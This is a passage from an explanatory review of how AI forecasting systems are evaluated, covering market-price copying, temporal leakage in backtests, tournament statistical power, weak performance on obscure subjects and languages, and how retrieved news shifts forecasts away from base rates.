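| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models show almost no skill without the price. When they see it, their score looks respectable, but they would have done better to copy the price unchanged. No comparison with and without the price exists for outside entries such as Cassi. The baseline models lack the tools and software of the tournament entries, so 51.5 is not an estimate of what Cassi would score without the price.

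The audit covers 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions and tests 527 entries against the market. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because some entries will look good by luck. Ninety were not clearly worse than the market, and if none of those had any real advantage, about two would still pass an ordinary 95% test. Cassi and the superforecaster median were the only two that passed.

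The author argues that the uncorrected results for these two, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, deserve some weight because other people had singled them out before the audit. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whose forecasts date from 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled it out because it ranked high on the same benchmark.

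The figure of 442 also makes the entries look slightly worse than they are, because the test compares them with the due-date price, which forecasters did not receive. In the fairer comparison with the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than copying that price.

A market price reflects what traders know about an obscure subject, how far they believe a rumour, and what they think the base rate is. A system that starts from the price can therefore do well on all three kinds of question even if it could not handle any of them without the price. Half of the questions are also nearly settled by the time forecasters see them, with a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%.

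Withholding the market price from an AI system may not be enough if the system can search for it. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times backtest on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Paleka and colleagues suggest accepting this reliance and measuring how much a system adds to the human forecast, which is roughly what ForecastBench's scoring does. That is a good test for someone who wants to trade, but it doesn't help someone who needs a forecast on a subject without a market.

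*The Copier Line* acknowledges that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, because a good forecaster may reach the same number independently. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so they had no handicap there. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems matched the superforecasters in May 2026 on the database questions, which have no market price to copy, so copying can't explain all of the systems' success.

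### Leakage in backtests

A backtest uses questions that have already resolved and tries to limit the system to information from before the outcome. Researchers get their results immediately, but later information often leaks in. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and set Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a strong clue from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. For example, a 2016 article had a sidebar about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.

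El Lahib and colleagues then picked 93 questions for which a page gave the answer and tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 0.11 with pages that contained strong clues. These questions were the worst cases, so leakage probably improves scores in an ordinary backtest by less, but the difference is large enough to make a forecaster with almost no skill look good.

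Later knowledge also makes obscure subjects easier to research. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "Yamal" and limited the results to the first half of 2022, the top five included a fan-forum discussion of the footballer Lamine Yamal, then 14. A search in 2022 would probably have ranked it much lower. Filters that discard updated pages can also spare the system misleading articles that a live forecaster would have read, because the original version of a page may have pointed to the wrong outcome.

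A backtest question can give away its own answer. Suppose a backtest in 2024 includes the question of whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. The answer must be Yes, because the question could not have resolved to No yet. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions.

Newer backtests take more precautions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) limits searches and data tools by date, uses a language model to check the results for leaks, and blocks the websites that settle the questions. An audit in *OracleProto* (2026) found leaks in 1.37% of 10,000 search results that had passed a filter. A forecast usually draws on many results, so the chance that at least one contains a leak is higher. With fifteen results, and if leaks occur independently, it is 1 − 0.9863^15, or about 19%. Leaks probably cluster on the same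 questions, which would lower that figure.

Search filters can't remove what a model learned in training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports substantial leakage even with ordinary prompts. It explains that telling a model to ignore later events fails because the model can't reliably identify which period its knowledge comes from.

Leakage was central to an early dispute about superhuman forecasting. In September 2024, Phan, Zeng and colleagues claimed in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that their bot, built on GPT-4o, performed better than experienced human forecasters. They had assumed that the model knew nothing after October 2023. Danny Halawi objected that it knew Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as House Speaker at the end of that month, which one of the questions asked about. He ran their code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023, and the bot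 did worse than the human crowd, with a Brier score of 0.195 compared with 0.141. *contra papers claiming superhuman ai forecasting*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, complained about how widely such claims had spread. GPT-4o is long out of date, so these results don't show how accurate current systems are.

### What live questions avoid

FutureEval's live questions rule out leakage of this kind. Metaculus's staff also write the questions by hand before the events, so the staff don't need to wait for a newspaper to report an outcome or for traders to take an interest. A threshold of $50,000 would probably have removed the 2024 questions about house prices in Virginia Beach and whooping cough in New Zealand.

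The questions are still a selective sample. Question writers presumably get many of their ideas from the news, and they need events that will resolve within the season and a public source that will settle the answer. A subject with no reliable records can't appear in any scored test, live or not, although a government or an investor may still want a forecast about it.

### How many questions it takes to see a weakness

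Live questions written by hand are slow to produce, and the Pros' time is expensive. For the 99 questions that the Pros answered in spring 2026, Metaculus reported a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. That interval also reveals how much the scores varied from one question to the next. For n questions with standard deviation s, it extends on each side of the average by

$$t \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

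where t is a multiplier that depends on n and equals 1.984 for 99 questions. The interval is 7.24 points wide, or 3.62 on each side, so

$$s = \frac{3.62 \times \sqrt{99}}{1.984} \approx 18.2$$

Suppose that ten of the 99 questions concerned obscure subjects and that scores on those varied by the same amount. For ten questions t is 2.262, and the interval extends on each side by

$$2.262 \times \frac{18.2}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 13$$

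A measured deficit of less than 13 points on the obscure questions therefore could not be distinguished from zero. Thirteen points is a large deficit, bigger than the bots' overall deficit in the first season. The bots would trail by that much if, for example, they gave 44% to events that happened and the Pros gave 50%.

The average would barely show a large deficit on obscure questions. If the two teams were exactly level on the other 89 questions, an average deficit of 12.4 points on ten obscure ones would produce the whole spring result of −1.25. The published results neither show that this happened nor rule it out.

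Thirteen points is also an optimistic threshold. If the true deficit were 13 points, a test on ten questions would detect it only about half the time. The deficit would have to be about 18 points for an 80% chance of detection. A brittle forecaster's scores would probably also vary more on its weak subjects, which would raise the threshold. With the larger spread of scores from the second quarter of 2025, about 42 points per question, the threshold on ten questions rises to 30 points.

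Rare but terrible forecasts are even easier to miss. If a bot makes a terrible forecast on one obscure question in ten, a test of ten obscure questions has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of including no such failures. Searching the results for weak spots afterwards can instead turn up ones that aren't real. Testing each of FutureEval's 17 subject categories separately at the 95% level gives a 58% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the bots and Pros are equally good at everything.

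The calculation treats the 99 questions as independent, but one event can decide several of them. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin that determines whether all the other coins will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. An honest forecaster answers 50% for every coin and has a logarithmic score of 0.69 per coin, where lower is better. A gambler who always answers two-thirds scores 0.64 if the coins favour heads and 0.87 if they favour tails. The honest forecaster does better on average, but if a second gambler always answers one-third, one of the two gamblers will almost always beat the honest forecaster when there are enough coins.

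A single real event, such as an election, can decide the answers to many questions in a test, so the top of a leaderboard may include systems that guessed that one outcome correctly by luck. Metaculus reduces this problem by choosing its bot team on different questions from the ones used to score it, but both sets come from the same season and may depend on the same event.

A tournament would need about 105 questions on obscure subjects to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point deficit on them, which is more than the Pros answered on all subjects that spring. Combining several seasons would supply enough questions, but the bots change between seasons, so the result would apply to a mixture of old and new systems.

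## Comparisons between well-covered and obscure subjects

Tournaments rarely include enough obscure subjects to test a forecaster on them. A researcher can instead compare well-covered and obscure subjects directly by asking a model the same question about many countries or companies that differ in how much press coverage they get. The results need careful interpretation, because subjects are obscure for different reasons and a web search helps with some more than others.

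### Three reasons why a subject can be obscure

A model's training data may contain too little text about an obscure subject. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), this is why models poorly retain knowledge about, for example, rare people and places, specialist fields, and languages with little online text. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the effect by grouping entries in Wikidata, a public database, by the number of facts in each. About 62% of the entries had fewer than 20 facts. Of DeepSeek V3.2's statements about these entries, 37% were correct, compared with 48% for the best-documented 5%. Llama 4 Scout showed no such trend, but it reproduced only about 9% of the recorded facts in any group, which left little room for a decline.

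The evidence on regions is mixed. *ListQA* (2026), a test of questions whose answers are lists of facts, found that models did worst on African and Asian subjects. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) found that four models invented more figures about countries in the Global North than about those in the Global South. The scoring may explain this, because many southern countries have low counts of things like patents, and a rough guess at a small number was more likely to count as accurate. A model may also produce a fact in one language but not in another. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, collected 500 questions of local interest for each of 31 languages and found that the language of the question substantially affected the answers.

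For other subjects, plenty of text exists but the system can't find or read it. The text may be in a local language, behind a paywall or inside a PDF. For example, local papers can cover a provincial election for weeks while an English search returns almost nothing about it.

A subject can also share its name with something better known. One of Karkar and Chopra's questions was whether applications to MATS, a training programme, would open in March. Without any news, the model answered Yes with a confidence of 0.58, on the grounds that MATS opens applications every March. Karkar and Chopra then searched for the text of the question and gave the model the resulting news snippets. Most were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, whose registration opens months before March. The model changed its answer to No, with a confidence of 0.35, but the applications did open in March.

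In that example the model already had the right knowledge, and the search displaced it. An agent that can search again might have noticed that a trade show has registrations rather than applications, so the mistake may be rarer in newer systems. But newer systems still make a subtler version of it. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested agents built on eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In the failures they traced, the models matched evidence to a question by topic rather than by exact event, for example by applying one coin's production timeline to a different coin.

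### Nemkova's forecasts for 22 countries

The most direct test of obscurity in forecasting is *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026), which covers armed conflict. It compares 22 countries by the number of English-language news articles about each country per conflict event there, from January 2020 to February 2026. The article counts come from GDELT, a database of world news, and the event counts come from ACLED, which also supplies many of ForecastBench's questions. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event, while Israel had 63.9, about 220 times as many.

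Nemkova calls a country under-covered if it has at most 2 articles per event. Seven countries qualify: Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Myanmar, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen. Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland have more than 10 and count as over-covered. The other eleven countries fall in between.

The question was always whether deaths from armed conflict in a given 30-day period would exceed 130% of their recent level. Nemkova held out the latest 30 months for each country as a test. Of these 660 cases, 132 (20%) were escalations. Two models from 2024, Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered Yes or No. In the first condition, they received only the country's name and the dates.

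Nemkova scores the answers with F1, which combines two other measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct Yes answers}}{\text{all Yes answers}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct Yes answers}}{\text{all escalations}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Llama answered Yes on all 210 under-covered cases. It therefore identified all 53 escalations, for a recall of 1, but only 53 of its 210 answers were right, for a precision of 0.252. These give an F1 of 0.403, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

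GPT-4o answered No on all 120 over-covered cases, missing the five escalations among them (four in Iran and one in Israel). Its F1 was 0 even though 115 of its answers were right, because F1 doesn't count correct No answers. If a share b of the cases are escalations, always answering Yes gives an F1 of 2b/(1 + b), and always answering No gives 0. F1 scores for groups of countries with different escalation rates therefore can't be compared with each other, only with the scores of simple rules like these on the same group.

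For comparison, Nemkova trained a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Its eleven inputs describe recent violence, such as the total number of deaths and the number in the deadliest single event, and don't include the country's name. A simpler "recent-trend rule" predicts Yes if deaths in the last two weeks were more than 1.3 times those in the two weeks before.

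| Method | F1, under-covered | F1, middle | F1, over-covered | F1, all | Yes answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Yes | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 | 20% |
| Recent-trend rule | 0.362 | 0.273 | 0.231 | 0.31 | 29% |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 | 30% |
| Llama, name and dates | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 | 24% |
| GPT-4o, name and dates | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 25% |
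| Llama, with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 | 21% |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 | 16% |

(The last column and the overall F1 of the recent-trend rule follow from the precision and recall that Nemkova reports for each group.)

Nemkova concludes that language models categorize conflicts instead of forecasting them, and that people in neglected countries get AI that can't tell a stable month from an escalating one.

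### Why the models gave one answer per country

The test's design should lead the models to give near-constant answers, whether or not the press covers the country. Their training data ends in late 2023 and the test months run from September 2023 to February 2026, so for most of the test they had only the name of a country to go on, while the regression had figures on the latest violence. A person forecasting violence in Mali for June 2025 and then for July 2025, without any news about either month, would probably also give the same answer twice.

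The results for individual countries are also hard to explain by coverage. The published precision and recall imply that Llama gave the same answer for all 30 months in 18 of the 22 countries. It always answered Yes in 13 of them, including Israel, which has the most coverage per event, and always answered No in Belarus, Colombia, Lebanon, Mexico and Poland. GPT-4o gave the same answer every month in 14 countries. It varied its answers in five of the seven under-covered countries and in none of the over-covered ones, the opposite of what we would expect if obscurity made a model repeat one answer.

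The number of articles per event is also a poor measure of how much a model has read about a country. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles, more than any other country in the study, but it falls in the middle group because it also had the most conflict events. Belarus counts as over-covered partly because it had hardly any conflict events.

Even allowing for these objections, Llama made a mistake about base rates. It answered Yes for Myanmar in every month, though violence there escalated in only 3 of 30. No country escalated in more than 40% of its test months, so a forecaster who knew only the base rates would have answered No everywhere (and scored an F1 of 0). Llama seems to have predicted that violence would get sharply worse because a war was already under way, and it made this mistake for Ukraine and Israel as well as Myanmar.

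GPT-4o's answer of No for Israel in October 2023 is also odd because Danny Halawi had found that GPT-4o's knowledge included events from the end of that month. Its training data probably included reports of the Hamas attack and the war that followed. If so, the model failed to use information it had learned in training.

The regression's overall lead over Llama, 0.402 to 0.374, may be due to chance. Nemkova ran each model once and reports no confidence interval. In a follow-up study with 65 escalations, a score of 0.278 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.200 to 0.353. With twice as many escalations, the interval would still extend about 0.05 either side of the score. The regression's widest lead is in the over-covered group, where it caught all five escalations with 22 Yes answers. If it had missed two of the five, its F1 for that group would have dropped from 0.37 to 0.24.

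An aid agency might still prefer Llama to the regression. Over all 660 cases, Llama missed 22 escalations and the regression missed 54. However, Llama gave 456 warnings, of which 110 were right, while the regression gave 256, of which 78 were right. The better choice depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed escalation.

### Event counts that stop too early

To address the possible objection that the models lacked information, Nemkova ran a second condition in which the prompt also gave the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months. Overall F1 fell for both models, to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o. Nemkova takes this as evidence that the models can't interpret the data, and says the regression did better with the same data.

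For a forecast about June, for example, the regression received figures on deaths and events in May, while the models received only the number of events in February, March and April. Nemkova acknowledges both differences. The forecast was about deaths, and a month with few events can have many deaths. The recent-trend rule looks only at deaths in the last four weeks, and its Yes answers were right almost as often as the regression's, so much of the useful information was probably in the month that the models did not receive.

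The models still used the counts poorly. Their Yes answers were right 21% and 16% of the time, compared with 20% for months chosen at random. They would have done better using only their existing knowledge of the countries. The effect varied considerably by country. In Myanmar, the least covered country, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.182 to 0.750 because it correctly predicted all three escalations with only five Yes answers. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, both models' scores fell to 0. Each country had too few escalations for these changes to support a claim about coverage in either direction.

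### Richer evidence for the same two models

In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), Nemkova and Indukuri gave Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o much more information. For each of 310 cases from Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Ukraine, the prompt contained conflict statistics from the previous 60 days, social and economic indicators, and the forecasts of two statistical models. The LLMs had to forecast whether deaths in the next two weeks would exceed 130% of a two-week baseline, which happened in 21% of cases.

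This removes most of the objection about timing, but the forecasts were still poor. Llama's F1 was 0.278, while always answering Yes would have scored about 0.347. Its Yes answers were right 22% of the time, barely above the 21% base rate. Nemkova and Indukuri also used Platt scaling to convert the models' stated confidence into probabilities, which gave Llama a Brier score of 0.166. Forecasting 21% for every question gives the same score (0.21 × 0.79), so with recent evidence in the prompt, Llama's confidence added nothing useful to the base rate.

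The study supports Nemkova's view that these models use conflict figures badly, but its results don't link the failure to obscurity. Llama did best on Somalia and worst on Myanmar, both under-covered countries. It also did worse on Ukraine than on Sudan.

The constant answers also varied with the prompt's wording and the procedure, which suggests they did not reflect a fixed belief about each country. Llama, which had answered Yes for Myanmar in every month of the first study, now predicted none of the escalations there. GPT-4o predicted 1 of the 65 escalations across the five countries, but 23 when Nemkova and Indukuri had it reconsider its first answer.

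An earlier study with older models gives weak support to the idea that coverage matters once a system searches. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 estimate deaths per month, with and without news summaries and recent conflict figures. The added material cut its average error for Iran from 176 deaths to 97, but the error for Sudan stayed at about 515 and the error for Somalia rose from 326 to 363. The error for Israel appears to have fallen from 218 to 94, but GPT-4's results for Israel with the added material are identical to Llama-2's without it, so one of the two sets is presumably a copying error. Iran is therefore the only reliable improvement.

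Both models in the 2026 studies are now about two years old. Nemkova notes that reasoning models remain untested, and neither model had a search tool. The studies therefore don't show how well a current AI forecaster would answer questions about Myanmar.

### Whether search makes up for missing knowledge

Newer evidence suggests that what a model remembers matters less once it can look things up. Wang and colleagues posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and let each agent search only for material published before then. They scored forecasts on the same kind of index as ForecastBench, where always answering 50% scores 50. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, at 55.0. With search, it read less than one page per question and gained 2.4 points. Kimi K3 scored 51.4 without search, but it read far more and gained 5.8 points, which brought it almost level.

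Across the eight models, those that read more pages tended to gain more from search, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation between the gain and accuracy before searching was only 0.24. Eight models is a small sample, and the ones that read more may differ in other ways, but Kimi K3's result shows that a weaker start doesn't always determine how well a model does.

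The kind of source also mattered. When agents could search only an archive of mostly English-language news, their average gains in technology, health and culture ranged from about 1.7 to 3.5 points. Adding the wider web raised these to between 4.0 and 6.3 points. In finance and economics, the archive alone helped about as much as the two together. Wang and colleagues suggest that questions about drug approvals or product launches often depend on a page from a regulator or a company, while the news covers central banks and economic statistics closely. This is good evidence that specialist pages help, but Wang and colleagues chose events that many people follow, such as the earnings of very large companies. On obscure subjects, such pages may be harder to find or may not exist.

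Language is one obstacle to finding information about obscure subjects. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 search tasks whose clues lead through people or places for which Wikidata has no English or Chinese name. To identify the town of Čelinac, for instance, an agent must find a church named in French and a person named in Serbian. Ten recent models got between 33.8% and 69.7% of the answers right, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest.

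Only 5.8% of the errors that Zeng and colleagues could classify came from agents that never went beyond the question's language and English. In 22.2%, the agent switched to the wrong languages, and in 37.8% it used at least one of the right languages but stopped before covering them all. Only 1.9% occurred after the agent had covered the right languages, followed every clue and come across the answer.

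That last figure understates how hard reading is. Zeng and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest step that the agent missed, so if an agent saw the answer but skipped a language, they count it as a language failure. They also discarded any task that single-language test searches could solve, so the scores don't measure how often an ordinary forecast needs several languages. The scores do show that agents often don't realize which language the missing information is in.

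*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) compares searching with reading more directly. Agents answered English questions either by searching a fixed collection of documents or after being given all the supporting ones. Giving them the documents raised accuracy by more than 55 percentage points when the evidence was in its original form, and by roughly 65 to 75 points when it was translated. Searching was clearly the larger obstacle. But agents given every supporting document still did worse when the evidence was translated, so they also lost some information in reading it.

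Many search tools turn the query and each document into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then look for close matches. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that such tools systematically miss rare names because they learned mainly from common ones. Keyword search does much better on simple questions about rare names, but *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* found that it performs far worse when the query is in English and the documents are not. A little-known person in a country with little English-language press is hard to find with either method, unless the agent knows how to spell the name in the local language.

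AI forecasters may also do worse when users write in languages other than English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026) translated a set of tasks for AI agents into ten languages and measured how often each agent succeeded within three attempts. The seven agents scored between 8.8 and 18.4 points lower than in English, and larger models didn't close the gap. The tasks were not forecasts, but someone who asks for a forecast in Amharic could plausibly have the same problem.

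### Amharic PDFs and specialist datasets

Some forecasting systems do reach such sources, as Preseen's agent did with the Amharic election results. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, says that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. This is an advantage on obscure subjects, where a human forecaster may not have the time or know the language. Mantic uses paid datasets to get information behind paywalls, which searching alone can't reach.

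These examples show that the barriers can be lowered, but they don't measure how much the extra sources improve a forecast. Preseen placed third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, but an overall rank doesn't show how well it forecasts subjects like the Ethiopian election. A controlled test would run the same agent on the same questions with and without the local documents, much as Wang and colleagues did with their news archive and the wider web. It would also need enough questions on subjects with few English sources.

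For the systems that read the most, much of the problem is probably now finding information through search rather than already knowing it. Finding more evidence doesn't guarantee a better answer, though. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) compared three search services on 100 hard questions. The first search returned supporting evidence for 24 questions with one service, 12 with another and 9 with the third, yet the agents finished with 25, 25 and 26 correct answers. Later searches may have made up some of the difference, but in some cases the agents had retrieved the answer and didn't use it.

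Heavy coverage can also hurt forecasts. In Wang and colleagues' test, search helped little or did harm on geopolitics questions. On these questions, Kimi K3, which gained the most from search overall, scored 4.8 points lower with search. The researchers suggest that the material published before the event was largely commentary and competing predictions. An agent can find a great deal of this about a famous conflict and still learn very little about what will happen next.

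## Experiments on base rates and news

When an AI forecaster retrieves fifteen articles on a question, its forecast should move from the base rate only as far as the articles justify. Researchers have found forecasters giving the news too much weight and too little, sometimes with both errors in the same model.

### How far one report should move a forecast

Suppose that 15% of questions of some kind resolve Yes. A certain type of report, such as an official hinting at a resignation, appears in 80% of the cases where the event is coming and in 20% of the cases where it isn't. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 4, and multiplying the base odds by it gives:

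$$\frac{0.15}{0.85} = 0.176, \qquad 0.176 \times 4 = 0.706, \qquad \frac{0.706}{1 + 0.706} = 0.414$$

The forecast should rise from 15% to about 41%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 questions, 15 resolve Yes, and 12 of those have the report. The other 85 resolve No, and 17 of those have it. So 12 of the 29 questions with the report resolve Yes.

Now suppose that five outlets carry the same report. The copies add no information, so the right forecast is still 41%. A forecaster that treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 4 every time:

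| Reports counted | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.176 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.706 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.82 | 74% |
| 3 | 11.3 | 92% |
| 4 | 45.2 | 98% |
| 5 | 181 | 99.4% |

A forecaster that ignores the report and stays at 15% worsens its expected Brier score by about 0.07. Ignoring the base rate and starting from even odds leads to a forecast of 80%, which worsens the score by 0.15. Counting the report five times worsens it by 0.34.

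If five outlets had each investigated the matter separately, a forecast of 99% could be right. The forecaster therefore has to work out where the articles got their information, which is hard from short summaries. Many articles also only discuss whether an event might happen. If such an article is about as likely to appear whether or not the event will happen, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should hardly change the forecast.

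### Retrieval when 15% of questions resolve Yes

Lu and Zhang designed their study to measure the effect of planted news, but they also ran their forecasters with only genuine articles. They tested two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, on 500 questions, 15% of which resolved Yes. The articles came from the 60 days before each forecast.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | AUC |
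|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no articles | 33% | 0.159 | 0.707 |
| Qwen, with articles | 49% | 0.250 | 0.722 |
| Qwen, with articles, base-rate prompt and stricter filter | 39% | 0.184 | 0.744 |
| Hermes, no articles | 42% | 0.192 | 0.719 |
| Hermes, with articles | 48% | 0.226 | 0.750 |
| Always 15% | 15% | 0.127 | 0.500 |
| Market price | – | 0.074 | – |

Reading news articles made both models' Brier scores worse. With the articles, Qwen did no better than always answering 50%. None of the five runs did as well as always answering 15%.

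The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen question that resolved Yes than to a randomly chosen one that resolved No. It measures only how well the forecaster ranks the questions, so adding 10 percentage points to every forecast leaves it unchanged.

A forecaster can therefore get better at ranking while its probabilities get worse. Suppose that articles raise its forecasts from 20% to 40% on questions that will resolve No, and from 25% to 55% on questions that will resolve Yes. The gap between the two groups triples, which makes the ranking more reliable if individual forecasts scatter around these values. But 85% of the questions resolve No, so most of the forecasts moved in the wrong direction. Ignoring the scatter, the Brier score worsens from 0.118 to 0.166.

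To see how much of Qwen's decline came from this general rise, split the Brier score into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = (\text{average forecast} - \text{share of Yes})^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

Without articles, Qwen's average forecast was 18 points too high, which adds 0.18², or about 0.032, to its score. With articles, it was 34 points too high, which adds about 0.116. The score worsened by 0.091 with articles, and the difference between these two amounts, 0.083, accounts for nearly all of that. Subtracting 34 points from every forecast would lower the score to about 0.134, close to the 0.127 for always answering 15%, but a live forecaster would need to know the share of Yes answers in advance.

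The improvement in ranking is less certain. Lu and Zhang say that retrieval raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.74, but the 0.74 comes from the run with the base-rate prompt. With the original prompt, Qwen's AUC rose only from 0.707 to 0.722. Because only 75 questions resolved Yes, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.035. Hermes's AUC rose by 0.031, so a small real improvement is plausible, but neither model's gain is clear on its own.

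Qwen's average forecast was 20% on questions for which no article passed the relevance filter and 46% on those with three to five articles. Some of that difference may be justified, because events that are about to happen probably attract more coverage. The questions without articles also seem unusual, since Qwen averaged 33% over the whole set when it was given no articles. In a better test, Qwen made a separate forecast from each article, plus one from no article, and the software took the median. The Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222. Reading the articles together therefore made the forecasts worse, as we would expect if Qwen counted overlapping reports as separate evidence. But 0.222 is still much worse than 0.159, so Qwen also gave single articles too much weight.

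In the base-rate prompt, Lu and Zhang told Qwen that most questions of this kind resolve No, that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen, and that it should be sceptical of speculative reports. In the same run, they kept at most five highly relevant articles instead of ten. The score improved to 0.184, but they changed the prompt and the filter together, so it is unclear which one helped. The prompt also gave Qwen useful information about the test set, where most questions did resolve No. The average forecast was still 24 points too high, and Qwen would have done better with the original prompt and no news.

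Some of the worst errors came from genuine articles that made the wrong outcome seem likely, such as coverage of a reported apology letter from Volodymyr Zelensky to Donald Trump and of a media deal between ESPN and the NFL. Lu and Zhang suggest that the model treats anything on the question's topic as strong evidence.

### Why news helps in other tests

In most other experiments, news improved forecasts on average, even for small models. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 216 Polymarket questions. The models could search an archive of Reddit posts up to the day before each market closed. Searching lowered the Brier score for eight of the nine. Qwen3-32B improved the most, from 0.234 to 0.179.

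Balancing the question set made this test more favorable to news. In the original pool, 83% of the markets resolved No, but Ye and colleagues balanced the final set so that 49% resolved Yes, to stop a model from scoring well with a constant guess. Qwen2.5-7B's average forecast rose from 33% to 49%, which matches the share of Yes outcomes in the balanced set. That rise would lower the Brier score by about 0.026 even if the model had learned nothing about any individual question. On a set where 15% of questions resolve Yes, the same rise would move the average forecast further from the actual share.

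The other choice was to include only markets where the Reddit posts strongly supported the outcome that had actually occurred, as judged by a language model. This made markets where Reddit had pointed to the wrong outcome less likely to be included. Even so, the researchers found that search made forecasts worse where the archive contained only speculation.

Question format matters too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) asks models to name an outcome rather than answer Yes or No, so a model can't go wrong by leaning towards Yes. It reports large gains from the first few articles, levelling off at about five, for both a version of Qwen3-8B and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3-8B is about the same size as the models that did worse with news in Lu and Zhang's study, so small models can benefit from retrieval in the right setting.

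*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026. Access to a news archive improved every model's Brier score. However, 190 of the events had more than two possible outcomes, such as the candidates in an election. The probabilities of these outcomes must add up to 100%, so news can't raise all of them at once, as it can with separate yes-or-no questions. The team also removed events for which the archive held too little evidence and events that were nearly settled, judging by market prices. The experiment is a fair test of whether agents can use good evidence, but it leaves out many questions where an agent does best to recognize that it has found nothing useful and stay near the base rate.

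*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also found that news helped on average, after comparing forecasts with and without news and market prices on 100 Kalshi events. Prices alone were nearly as good as prices and news together. *ForeDreamer* (2026) similarly found that web search improved forecasts on average on questions from the same benchmark.

These results don't contradict Lu and Zhang's, because a model can learn something real from an article and also raise its forecast too much. On balanced or multiple-option questions, the useful information affects the score more than the overestimation does. But overestimation can outweigh it on a long list of improbable events, such as when a user asks which of 50 companies might go bankrupt this year.

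### Gains and losses by subject

Karkar and Chopra tested four larger models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each answered 150 yes-or-no questions twice, once without news and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question's date. The table shows the average share of correct answers across the four models. Each category has 25 questions.

| Category | Without news | With news | Change (points) |
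|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | +12 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | +7 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | +1 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | −5 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | −10 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | −14 |
| All | 63.7% | 62.2% | −1.5 |

The gains and losses from news almost cancel out. GPT-5 was the only model to improve overall, from 94 correct answers to 99. Karkar and Chopra conclude that news helps in some subjects and hurts in others through recency bias, rumours and confusion over names.

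The sample is too small to establish the pattern by subject. With 25 questions, the standard error of a model's accuracy is up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{25}} = 0.10$$

or 10 percentage points. The largest changes were for GPT-4.1 on finance, which rose from 40% to 68%, and for DeepSeek-R1 on entertainment, which fell from 68% to 40%. Each is a net change of seven questions. Averaging over four models helps less than it seems to, because all four answered the same questions and probably read much the same snippets. The pattern also differs from the one in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, where news seemed to help more in politics than in sports.

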